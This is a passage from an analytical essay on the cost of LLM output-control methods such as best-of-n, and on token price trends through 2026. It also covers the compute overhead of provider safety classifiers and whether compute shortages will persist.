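If prices fall by a factor of g each year, a plain answer will cost c / gᵗ after t years. The extra cost then equals v at

t = ln((k − 1) · c / v) / ln g

If a method uses k = 16 times the compute of an ordinary output that costs c = $0.01, the extra cost is $0.15. If the added control is worth v = $0.01, prices have to fall 15-fold before the extra cost matches that value. That takes 1.2 years if prices fall 10× a year, 1.7 years at 5× and 5.1 years at 1.7×.

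With a million requests a year and prices falling 5× a year, the developer in this example would lose about $70,000 by using the method before the break-even point. The method can never earn more than $10,000 a year, so the developer would need more than nine years from the start to make a net profit.

Ng's advice to deploy early applies only to applications that are marginally too expensive. If the extra cost were 20% above v, falling prices would close the gap in six weeks, and the loss before then would be about $110. A developer might accept that loss to win users or gather data before competitors do. For a method that costs 15 times its value, it makes more sense to build the system so that k is easy to change, and to raise k later.

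### How fast have prices fallen?

The relevant rate is how fast the quality-adjusted price falls, meaning the price of reaching a fixed level of performance with any model. In March 2025, Epoch AI published estimates based on six benchmarks and about three years of prices. For each performance milestone, such as GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, Epoch AI tracked the price per token of the cheapest models that matched it and fitted a steady rate of decline. The estimated declines ranged from 9× to 900× a year, depending on the milestone, with 40× a year for GPT-4's science score.

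Prices fell less steadily than these rates suggest. The price of matching GPT-4 on the science questions fell from $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 to $0.13 in May 2024, then barely changed, reaching $0.12 that December. The highest rates also come from short periods. The price of matching GPT-4o, a stronger model, on the same questions fell from $7.50 to $0.12 in seven months, or nearly 900× a year on the fitted curve. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not persist.

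Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found slower falls. They multiplied the tokens that each model used on a benchmark by the price per token, which gives the cost of running the whole test. They then fitted

log(cost of the test) = β₀ + β₁ · performance + β₂ · time

where β₂ is the yearly change in cost at constant performance. They focused on models that no earlier model had beaten on both cost and score. For these, costs fell by 5× to 10× a year between April 2024 and October 2025. On the same science questions that Epoch AI used, the cost fell 31× a year in the highest performance band but only 1.7× in the lowest. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, they had so few data points that they couldn't rule out no fall at all.

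Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their estimates are lower than Epoch AI's. They accounted for the number of tokens each model writes, and newer models often write far more. For example, a model that costs a tenth as much per token but writes five times as many tokens costs half as much to use. They also started a year later, after the first rapid price falls, and included almost ten times as many models per benchmark. Their measure suits the waiting-time formula better because c is the cost of a whole answer rather than of a token.

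Part of the fall in token prices comes from competition, which can't lower prices indefinitely. To separate this from technical progress, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models. Any company can serve these models, so their prices should be close to their running costs. After also removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they attributed a price drop of about 3× a year to better algorithms. If competition had already pushed margins to a minimum and hardware stopped getting cheaper, the wait in the example would be about 2.5 years.

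An earlier analysis by Gundlach and colleagues found that input prices were falling almost twice as fast as output prices. Best-of-n and reasoning use their extra compute mainly to generate output, so a forecast based on a blend of the two prices will tend to overstate how quickly these methods will get cheaper.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports even slower price declines, using list prices up to March 2026. Prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models. The estimate for flagship models was 3.59 years, but the fitted curve explained only 3% of the variation, so flagship prices had no clear trend.

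Du's figures don't track the price of a fixed level of quality, because Du sorted models into tiers partly by price, counting anything above $5 per million input tokens as a flagship. When a given level of quality became cheap enough, the models offering it fell into a lower tier, so the flagship trend left out that price drop. The figures do roughly show what tokens will cost a customer who always buys from the same tier.

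The table applies each rate to the example of k = 16, c = $0.01 and v = $0.01:

| Estimate | What is held constant | Fall per year | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, GPT-4's science score | performance | 40× | 0.7 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, highest band | performance | 31× | 0.8 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, main range | performance | 5× to 10× | 1.2 to 1.7 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, algorithms only | performance | 3× | 2.5 years |
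| Gundlach and colleagues, lowest band | performance | 1.7× | 5.1 years |
| Du, economy models | price tier | 1.9× | 4.3 years |
| Du, mid-tier models | price tier | 1.6× | 6.1 years |
| Du, flagship models | price tier | 1.2× | 14 years |

None of these estimates holds controllability constant. The benchmarks mostly test knowledge, mathematics and programming, so the price of getting a model to follow complicated instructions reliably may have fallen at a different rate.

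### The price cuts of late 2026

Prices of small models fell especially fast in the second half of 2026. The table gives input and output prices per million tokens. The GPT-5.6 figures come from *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) confirms the cut to Sol. The Claude figures come from Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* and Willison's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026).

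| Model | Date | Earlier price | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 30 July | $1.00 / $6.00 | $0.20 / $1.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30 July | $2.50 / $15.00 | $2.00 / $12.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21 August | $5.00 / $30.00 | $4.00 / $20.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna (after GPT-5.6 Luna) | 22 September | $0.20 / $1.20 | $0.10 / $0.50 |
| GPT-6 Sol (after GPT-5.6 Sol) | 22 September | $4.00 / $20.00 | $2.00 / $10.00 |
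| Claude Haiku 5.5 (after Haiku 4.5) | 7 October | $1.00 / $5.00 | $0.10 / $0.50 |

The price of Luna's output fell from $6 to $0.50 per million tokens in under eight weeks, and the newer version scored higher on benchmarks. Sixteen 1,000-token answers from GPT-6 Luna cost $0.008 in output, while one such answer from GPT-5.6 Luna had cost $0.006 in early July.

The cuts also change the worked example. A 1,000-token answer from GPT-6 Sol costs $0.01, so for a developer who needs Sol, the extra cost at k = 16 is still 15 times the control's $0.01 value. On GPT-6 Luna, the extra cost is $0.0075, which is less than the control is worth. Developers for whom Luna is good enough don't need to wait for prices to fall further.

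Providers' own comparisons also suggest large falls in quality-adjusted prices. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) puts Luna's cost per task at about 6% of that of the previous year's frontier models for comparable performance, a 17-fold fall in a year. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* (October 2025) reports coding performance similar to that of Sonnet 4, then five months old, at a third of the cost. Companies choose the comparisons they advertise, so these falls are probably larger than is typical.

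Some of the list prices overstate the saving. Willison found that Haiku 5.5 splits the same text into about 1.25 times as many tokens as Haiku 4.5, so the tenfold cut in the price per token is an eightfold cut for the same text. Haiku 5.5's price per token is also five times higher for prompts over 100,000 tokens. Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5*, puts the overall saving at around 75%, compared with the 90% cut in the price per token for shorter prompts.

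It isn't clear how much of the fall in prices will last. The cut to GPT-5.6 Sol was promotional and guaranteed only until 21 November. OpenAI attributes the July cuts to greater efficiency. It says work done by its own model lowered the cost of serving by 20% through rewritten low-level code, and raised the efficiency of generating tokens by more than 15% through experiments. Together these gains would explain a cut of about 30%, so Luna's 80% cut must have had other causes too. OpenAI points to years of other improvements, while Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models.

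List prices for a product line can also rise. The first Claude Haiku, from 2024, cost $0.25 per million input tokens and $1.25 per million output tokens. Later versions cost $0.80 and $4, then $1 and $5 (Willison, *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*). A customer who always moved to the newest Haiku paid four times as much per token in late 2025 as at the start, although each version was more capable. At the top of the market, GPT-6 Astra launched in September 2026 at $10 and $50, 2.5 times the promotional price of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to CloudZero, which sells cost-tracking tools.

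### What a lower price doesn't change

Cheaper tokens are no reason to choose a method if another gives the same control with less compute, because a price cut doesn't change k. If fine-tuning or a well-written prompt gives the same control at k = 1 as best-of-16 gives at k = 16, it costs less to run at any token price.

Falling token prices can be a reason to choose a method that gives more control. Suppose one method has k = 2 and is worth $0.02 per request, while another has k = 16 and is worth $0.03. When a plain answer costs $0.01, the first method gains $0.01 per request after its extra cost, and the second loses $0.12. When a plain answer costs $0.0005, the first gains $0.0195 and the second gains $0.0225. The second method still gives less control per dollar, but its additional control is now worth more than it costs.

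Lower token prices also weaken the case for engineering work that saves tokens. Suppose that fine-tuning a model to replace best-of-16 costs $20,000 in staff time and saves $0.15 per request. The work pays for itself after about 133,000 requests. If token prices fall tenfold and salaries don't, that rises to about 1.33 million requests. Ng similarly advised teams to build something useful first and not to put much effort into optimising cost.

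The saving could also pay for a stronger model. GPT-6 Sol costs 20 times as much per token as GPT-6 Luna, so the price of twenty Luna answers would buy one Sol answer of the same length. The better choice depends on the requirement. If a program can check the output and Luna passes 30% of the time, thirteen Luna answers give a 99% chance that at least one passes, for about two-thirds of the price of one Sol answer. But if the answer needs facts that Luna can't supply, Sol is the better choice, just as the larger model was better in the comparison with guidance.

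The price per token can be misleading. GPT-6 Astra's tokens cost 2.5 times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the testing company Artificial Analysis, quoted by Willison, found that the two models cost about the same on its index of coding agents at maximum effort, with Astra scoring 2 points higher. Astra presumably needed fewer tokens. It is therefore more useful for a developer to compare the cost of finished work that meets the requirement.

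Extra compute also takes time, and lower token prices don't necessarily shorten the wait. Willison asked Haiku 5.5 to draw a pelican on a bicycle at several effort settings. The drawing took 7 seconds and cost less than a tenth of a cent at low effort, but took 5 minutes and 9 seconds and cost 3.4 cents at maximum effort. The same number of tokens would have cost 34 cents at Haiku 4.5's price, so the price cut saved about 30 cents but didn't shorten the wait. If someone whose time is worth $30 an hour waited for the maximum-effort drawing, that time would cost about $2.60, far more than the tokens.

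The condition for using a method then becomes

(k − 1) · c + w · d < v

where d is the added delay in seconds and w is the cost of each second. Even free tokens would leave the second term. Customers can sometimes pay to reduce it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI sells a fast mode that is up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price, which suggests that many customers value speed more than cheap tokens. Newer models can also be faster. OpenAI describes Luna as almost nine times as fast as comparable models from a year earlier. Methods that run in parallel, such as best-of-n, suffer less from this problem than longer reasoning does.

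### Do users keep quality constant?

The waiting-time formula assumes that developers keep using answers of the same quality as the price falls, but many don't. Gundlach and colleagues found that the average cost of running a benchmark had stayed flat or risen, even though the cost of reaching any given score had fallen. Newer models were larger and reasoned for longer, which used up the savings. Testing some models on SWE-bench Verified cost thousands of dollars.

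For a developer who always uses the best available model, c may never fall. If c stays constant, then g = 1 and the formula has no solution, so a method that is too expensive today will remain too expensive. The developer is spending the savings from lower prices on capability instead of control. That may be sensible, but it means that falling prices alone don't make the control method affordable.

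More recent data suggest that many businesses are willing to use models less advanced than the frontier ones. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports figures from Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending. The average price that US businesses paid fell 41%, from $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to $0.68 in September. Part of the drop came from price cuts and part from customers switching to cheaper models. The share of usage on frontier models fell from about 53% to 45% between early August and September.

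Customers were buying a different mix of models, so this fall isn't adjusted for quality. But a company that moves a routine task from a flagship to a small model saves a lot of money, and it could spend some of that on checking and redrawing the small model's answers. A GPT-6 Luna token costs a hundredth as much as a GPT-6 Astra token, so even at k = 16 the bill would be 84% lower.

The value of extra control may also shrink as models improve. If a model meets the requirement on 70% of requests without help, a control method can fix at most 30% of them, and that limit falls to 5% with a newer model that meets it on 95%. In Schweisthal and colleagues' tests, choosing among many answers helped an older small model far more than a newer one, even with a good scorer.

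Suppose that v falls by a factor of h each year. The formula then has g / h in place of g:

t = ln((k − 1) · c / v) / ln(g / h)

If prices fall 5× and v halves each year, the wait in the example rises from 1.7 years to 3.0. If v fell as fast as the price, the method would never become worthwhile. But v wouldn't fall that fast for every requirement, because developers also give better models harder instructions. On ComplexIF, for example, open models still failed most of the time in 2026.

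### When errors cost more than tokens

The best reply to all these objections is that the cost of tokens is often trivial next to the cost of a mistake. The value of control is roughly

v = (reduction in the failure rate) · (cost of a failure)

Suppose that a method with k = 16 lowers the share of bad answers from 5% to 2%. The table shows how much a failure has to cost before the method pays for itself, for an answer of 1,000 output tokens at September 2026 prices, excluding the prompt and the scorer:

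| Model | Plain answer | Extra cost at k = 16 | Break-even cost of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.0005 | $0.0075 | $0.25 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $0.01 | $0.15 | $5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $0.05 | $0.75 | $25 |

If an employee who costs $30 an hour needs ten minutes to correct a wrong invoice, each failure costs $5. Best-of-16 would then break even on Sol and clearly save money on Luna. An error in a contract or a medical record could cost thousands of dollars, and if the extra compute prevented such errors at the same rate, it would be worth buying at any plausible token price. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* also lists the cost of error among the factors that should determine how much a business spends on a task.

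This reply justifies extra compute where mistakes are expensive, but it doesn't depend on falling prices, because developers with a lot at stake could already afford these methods in 2023. Lower prices matter for requests where control is worth less. When the price of a plain answer falls from $0.01 to $0.0005, the extra cost at k = 16 falls from $0.15 to $0.0075, so the method becomes worthwhile for every request where control is worth between $0.0075 and $0.15. These requests probably include much of customer service, data extraction and routine writing.

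The reply also assumes that the method reduces failures. With a poor scorer, best-of-n can make answers worse. In that case v is negative, and the method isn't worth using even if tokens are free.

### What overhead do providers accept for safety?

Safety systems are a good test of what companies will pay for control, because a harmful answer can be very damaging and the provider pays for the extra compute. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, a reasoning model that reads a written policy and judges whether content complies with it. In some launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of total compute for safety reasoning. If the other 84% went to everything else, k was about 1.19 (100/84).

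OpenAI can change the policy Safety Reasoner applies by giving it a new text, whereas changing an ordinary classifier's policy means retraining it. Ordinary classifiers run faster, though, and can be more accurate when developers have tens of thousands of labelled examples. OpenAI typically starts a launch with strict policies and relatively heavy use of Safety Reasoner, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks.

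Even so, OpenAI doesn't run Safety Reasoner on everything. In areas such as self-harm, small classifiers first pick out the relevant content, and the tool reviews only that. In some cases, the review runs alongside the conversation, so the user doesn't have to wait.

Anthropic reduced its overhead much further. Its first Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for harmful content, raised compute costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. That overhead is about 19% of total compute, close to OpenAI's 16%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on the next version, reports that both increases limited how widely the first system could be deployed.

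The next version adds about 1% to compute on Claude Opus 4 traffic. During a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 0.05% of harmless requests. Anthropic first replaced the separate classifiers for requests and answers with one that reads both together, which raised compute by 50%. It then added a first check that uses less compute, so that only suspicious conversations reach the combined classifier. That check is now a probe, a very small classifier that reads activations the model has already computed and so needs almost no compute of its own. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the final system uses one-fortieth as much compute as running the combined classifier on every conversation.

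The overhead of such a two-stage system is

overhead = (cost of the first check) + (share passed on) · (cost of the second check)

with both costs as fractions of the cost of a plain answer. For example, if the first check costs 0.1%, the second costs 50% and the first passes on 2% of conversations, the overhead is 0.1% + 0.02 · 50%, or 1.1%.

Google has taken a similar approach with Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a probe handles the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast general-purpose model. The combination classified content better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the inference cost. Since a probe uses almost no compute, this suggests that Flash processed only about 2% of the inputs. Google has since deployed probes in production.

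These companies reduced the overhead themselves rather than only waiting for cheaper tokens. Going from 23.7% to 1% cut the extra compute by a factor of about 24, while a year of falling prices would have cut its cost by a factor of 5 to 10 at Gundlach and colleagues' main rate. A provider also has a reason to lower k that a customer doesn't, because while chips are scarce, compute used for safety checks can't serve other users, whatever the token price.

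Customers accept far higher overheads for reasoning, where k is often around 10 or more, because reasoning can improve a large share of their answers, while a safety check changes very few. Suppose one request in 10,000 would lead to a failure that costs $100. A perfect check is worth only $0.01 per request on average. But if a cheap first check can pick out a group in which one request in ten would fail, a careful second check is worth up to $10 on each of those. Even sixteen answers from GPT-6 Astra would be cheap by comparison. The same approach could work for tone or format if a cheap signal can identify the requests where a plain answer is likely to fail.

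## Is a shortage of compute a lasting limit?

A provider can sell tokens cheaply and still not have enough chips to produce them. In the first half of 2026, chips were scarce enough that Anthropic cut its customers' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times, according to Epoch AI. If such a shortage lasts, it could rule out control methods that price cuts had made affordable, because a lower price doesn't reduce the chip time needed to generate sixteen answers.

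### Three costs that moved apart

"Compute costs" can mean the rent for a chip, the total bill, or the price of a given result. In 2026, the first two rose and the third fell.

The table shows hourly rental prices for Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip, reported by three companies that track the market. The Ornn and SemiAnalysis figures come from Сизов (2026), *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*. The Silicon Data figures come from TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* and Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*.

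| Index | Change in B200 rent | Latest rent per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Ornn | up 40% in three months | $8.92 (early December) |
| SemiAnalysis | up 20% in three months | $6.62 (early December) |
| Silicon Data | up 28% from May to November | $6.94 (21 November) |

The highest rent is about a third above the lowest, so the direction is more reliable than any single figure.

Total spending on compute also rose. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026 and has signed about $800 billion in chip contracts. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. But spending can grow just because a company does more, and less than a third of Anthropic's compute spending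 went on serving customers.

The price of a given level of performance is falling faster than it did for any earlier transformative technology, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The average price per token has also dropped. Silicon Data's index, which weights each model's price by usage, fell from $0.79 per million tokens on 14 November to $0.65 a week later. But the index doesn't hold quality constant, so it also falls when customers switch to cheaper models, even if no model's price changes.

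Rents and token prices can move in opposite directions because efficiency comes between them:

cost per token = rent per hour / tokens produced per hour

Epoch AI estimates that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips serving Kimi K2.6 produces 400,000 output tokens per second, or 20 million per chip per hour. At the B200 rent of $6.94 an hour, a million output tokens would cost about $0.35 in rent if the chips were always busy. A 28% rise in rent would have raised that cost from $0.27 to $0.35, but if better software had doubled output at the same time, the cost would have fallen to about $0.17.

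Phillips (2026), in the Axios article *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, draws a gloomier conclusion from the divergence, which is that AI already costs more to provide than companies can charge for it and that the gap is growing. That may be true of total costs, including training and new data centres, but it doesn't seem to be true of answering requests, since Downing reports that Claude's revenue covers the cost of serving it. Moving to smaller models also lowers both the average price and the average compute per token, so it needn't reduce margins.

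### How fast are capacity and demand growing?

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce if they all served Kimi K2.6. The estimate covered the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI used the same speed calculation as for a single rack, but adjusted it to match 111 real test runs because the original calculation had overestimated speeds by a factor of five on average.

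| Input and output tokens per request | World capacity, output tokens per second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million |

Longer prompts alone cut capacity by a factor of 40. For a fixed model and request length, Epoch AI expects capacity to grow 3.4× a year. Memory bandwidth is growing slightly faster, at 4.1× a year, but arithmetic throughput is growing more slowly and limits capacity in the long run.

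Demand is harder to measure. The number of tokens Google processes has been growing by about 10× a year, and the newsletter Exponential View's count for all providers has been growing at about the same rate. Epoch AI calculated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple do, those engineers alone would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second.

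At these rates, the ratio of demand to capacity grows by a factor of 10 / 3.4, or about 2.9, each year. For requests with 25,000 input tokens, capacity was 30 times the low estimate of the engineers' demand and 1.5 times the high estimate. Demand would therefore catch up with capacity in a little over three years on the low estimate and in under five months on the high one. For the longest requests, the high estimate was already eight times capacity.

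Epoch AI's capacity figures are too low in one respect, because they leave out 60% of the world's computing power, but they also overstate capacity by assuming that the chips they count only serve users. If about a third of all chips served users, which is roughly the limit for Anthropic's own chips judging by its bill, the two errors would almost cancel out, and the 6 billion would become 5 billion.

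A more serious problem is that tokens and compute can grow at different rates. As Epoch AI notes, nobody outside the companies knows how large the models producing those tokens are. Gundlach and colleagues credited better algorithms with cutting the cost of a given result by a factor of about 3 each year. That saving would offset nearly all of the yearly 2.9× gap if customers used it to run smaller models, but none of it if they used it to get better answers from models as large as before.

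Epoch AI's newer estimates fall on both sides of 3.4×. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6×, but 8-bit arithmetic capacity only 2.6×. The 4.6× figure also accounts for memory and communication between chips, which matter more for agents because their prompts are long. Epoch AI expects the 4.6× pace to slow.

Chip sales suggest that growth in computing power has slowed. Epoch AI reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, compared with roughly 6× in 2023. Sales may only have paused before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. There was no such pause for Google's chips, whose supplier, Broadcom, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

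### How much of that growth would control use?

Suppose a provider applies a control method to a share f of its traffic, measured by compute. The other traffic stays as it was, so total compute becomes

(1 − f) + f · k = 1 + f(k − 1)

times what it was before. If capacity grows by a factor of G each year, the method uses up this many years of growth:

t = ln(1 + f(k − 1)) / ln G

The last three columns of the table apply Li's two growth rates and Epoch AI's May estimate.

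| k | Share of traffic | Total compute | Growth used at 2.6× a year | At 3.4× | At 4.6× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 1.1 | 36 days | 28 days | 23 days |
| 2 | 100% | 2 | 8.7 months | 6.8 months | 5.5 months |
| 16 | 1% | 1.15 | 53 days | 42 days | 33 days |
| 16 | 10% | 2.5 | 11.5 months | 9 months | 7.2 months |
| 16 | 100% | 16 | 2.9 years | 2.3 years | 1.8 years |

The growth in available compute needed to cover an overhead depends as much on the share of traffic affected as on the overhead factor. Doubling the compute for every request would take about seven months of growth, which the industry could absorb if it wanted to. A 16-fold overhead would take over two years of growth if applied to every request, but about six weeks if applied to 1% of traffic. Anthropic's safety classifiers, which add about 1% to compute, take three days of growth.

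The share must be measured in compute, not requests. If the controlled requests are three times as long as the others, 10% of requests is 25% of the compute, and k = 16 then raises total compute to 4.75 times its original level instead of 2.5 times.

This calculation also assumes that all growth in compute is available for extra passes. When machines are full, extra passes displace other requests. If a fraction f of requests use k passes each instead of one, a provider with fixed capacity can serve only 1 / (1 + f(k − 1)) as many requests as before. If 10% of requests use extra passes, that is 40% at k = 16 and 91% at k = 2. A provider with 5% more capacity than it needs could run k = 16 on only one request in 300 without turning any away.

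### The case for a lasting limit

New capacity depends on things that money can't buy quickly. The supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory built into AI chips, limits chip production, according to Li and Bye (2026) in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. But electricity has replaced chips as the main constraint, according to The Next Web's *AI’s power crunch is sending data-centre builders to the banks*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. Both may be right, since memory limits how many chips get made and power limits how many can run, in which case easing one shortage would still leave the other.

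Construction is slow for similar reasons. Anthropic is getting 1.43 gigawatts of data-centre capacity from five projects, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Using several developers is faster because sites with a large power connection, permits and equipment are scarce. Borrowing was easier. Investors lent nearly $50 billion for a programme that Anthropic had announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, though Google and Broadcom agreed to cover part of the losses if the payments stopped.

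Even if supply grows quickly, demand may grow with it. Under the Jevons paradox, using a resource more efficiently can increase total use of it, because the lower cost makes new uses worthwhile. Cheaper tokens have increased use. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price fell 39% from October, while spending rose 8%.

Heavy users show how far demand for compute could grow. Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. This rate can't continue for long, since it would mean a 4,000-fold increase in a year. But if even a small part of this use spread to ordinary companies, it would take up a lot of new capacity.

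The research firm Gartner forecasts that the cost of each agentic workflow, a task that an agent completes in many steps, will rise fivefold through 2028. This could happen even if tokens became much cheaper. If the price per token fell tenfold over the same period, each workflow would have to use 50 times as many tokens to match the forecast. Some of those tokens might go to checking and retrying, which are themselves ways of controlling output. A company whose agents already do this will have less room in its budget to multiply its compute use again for more control.

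### The case for a passing one

In July 2026, the technology analyst Benedict Evans called the shortage "transitory" in *Ways to think about token pricing*. He points out that more than a trillion dollars of data-centre spending has yet to turn into capacity, and that inference efficiency is still improving rapidly. He also attributes the crunch of early 2026 to sudden demand from software development alone, a fairly small field.

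Evans prefers to compare the shortage to mobile data. Around 2010, a surge in use overwhelmed the networks, and operators rushed to add capacity and change their pricing. Traffic has since grown by several orders of magnitude, and carrying it has become a low-margin business. But Evans doesn't treat the comparison as a forecast, and he notes that a consumer use with hundreds of millions of daily users would overwhelm today's infrastructure at any price. His argument gives good reason to expect this shortage to end, but it doesn't rule out another.

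Judging by Li and Bye's numbers, the supply of compute could overshoot demand. They estimate that if only a fifth of the compute due over the next two years served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenues keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. To close the gap, demand would have to grow even faster or prices fall a lot. Otherwise, many chips would sit idle, and extra passes would cost providers very little.

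Prices on long contracts also suggest that buyers and sellers expect the shortage to ease. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that data-centre owners earn about $40 million per megawatt a year on contracts of three to six months, but only $9.7 million to $18.7 million on five-year contracts. The gap is partly because owners normally accept less for a guaranteed income and chips lose value as they age. But few owners would lock in less than half the current rate if they expected that rate to last for five years. The B200 rents tracked by Silicon Data fit this pattern. From May to November, they rose 28% for immediate use but only 14% on two-year contracts.

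By late November, there were already signs that the shortage was easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply". *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, also from The Information, cites brokers who deal with startups doing so. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026) reports that SpaceX cut its rents for small groups of Nvidia's Blackwell chips by 20% to 35%, and that Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips. On Ornn's index, the price of the B200 had fallen 8.8% from its November high, and the price of the newer B300 had fallen 24% from its October high.

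This evidence is only a few weeks old, and people in the market disagree about what it means. New US restrictions on serving Chinese users had just pushed some customers out. The head of one cloud company told TechCrunch, in comments that Сизов repeats, that this might free up about a gigawatt of capacity. Ornn's head of markets called the dip a one-off, and Silicon Data's head of research had seen no effect on demand. Even after the dip, renting a B200 cost far more than it had three months earlier.

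Business spending is also slowing. Ara Kharazian, an economist at Ramp, told Phillips that the companies using AI most are "slowing down their spend the most", because a fairly cheap model can now do much of their work. Lower spending doesn't necessarily mean less demand for chips. If providers cut prices by accepting lower margins, customers can pay less and use just as many chips.

In November, paid token use rose 79% and spending rose about 8%, so the growth in compute use depends on why the price per token fell. If price tracks compute per token, as it would if customers were only moving to smaller models, compute use also rose about 8%. At 8% a month, it would grow about 2.5× in a year, almost exactly the growth rate of chip sales. If the price cuts came entirely out of margins, compute use rose 79% in a single month, which no supply could match for long. The truth is probably somewhere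 in between. One month is also too little to extrapolate from, since spending had risen 40% in October.

### What would change each side's mind?

If compute rents fell for two or three quarters while token use kept growing, that would be evidence against a lasting limit, because it would mean capacity and efficiency were outpacing demand. A fall caused by customers losing access to chips, as with the Chinese restrictions, would be weaker evidence. Other evidence against a lasting limit would be providers dropping their peak-hour quotas, or rates on short contracts falling to those on five-year ones.

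If chip rents are still rising a year after Rubin chips arrive in large numbers, that would be a reason to doubt that the shortage will pass. A rise in five-year rates towards short-term ones would be stronger evidence, since buyers would then be paying to protect themselves against years of scarcity. A rise in the price of an unchanged model would also be stronger evidence, because it would mean that efficiency gains no longer covered the cost of chips. A drop in the average token price would not settle the question, because a change in the mix of models can cause it.

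### Who goes without?

A shortage of compute is worst for providers of frontier models at peak hours, when an extra pass for one customer takes chip time from another. At quiet hours, the same pass may cost them almost nothing. A company that needs sixteen drafts of a monthly report can generate them overnight, but a live chat service has to respond immediately. Scarcity was also expensive for small companies that rented their own chips in the autumn. SpaceX had been charging them $15 to $15.50 per chip-hour, while large customers such as Anthropic and Google paid about $10 to $12. The November cut brought small customers down to roughly the same price.

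Buyers of cheap models have mostly escaped the shortage. Epoch AI expected a shortage to raise the price of frontier models while everyday users moved to smaller ones, which need far less hardware. Li and Bye estimate that, with the best models, the hardware due over the next two years could run enough agents to match the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient open model, the same chips could match 8 billion, or 11 to 57 times as many. Sixteen attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro (k = 16) would therefore take 0.3 to 1.4 times the chip time of one plain run of a frontier model, so they may put less strain on supply when the smaller model can meet the requirement.

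People who run open models on machines they already own don't rent hardware or compete for a provider's chips. They usually have enough spare compute for a few parallel passes, and they can use token-level guidance and activation steering. Their limit is memory, which determines how large a model they can run and how many answers it can write at once.
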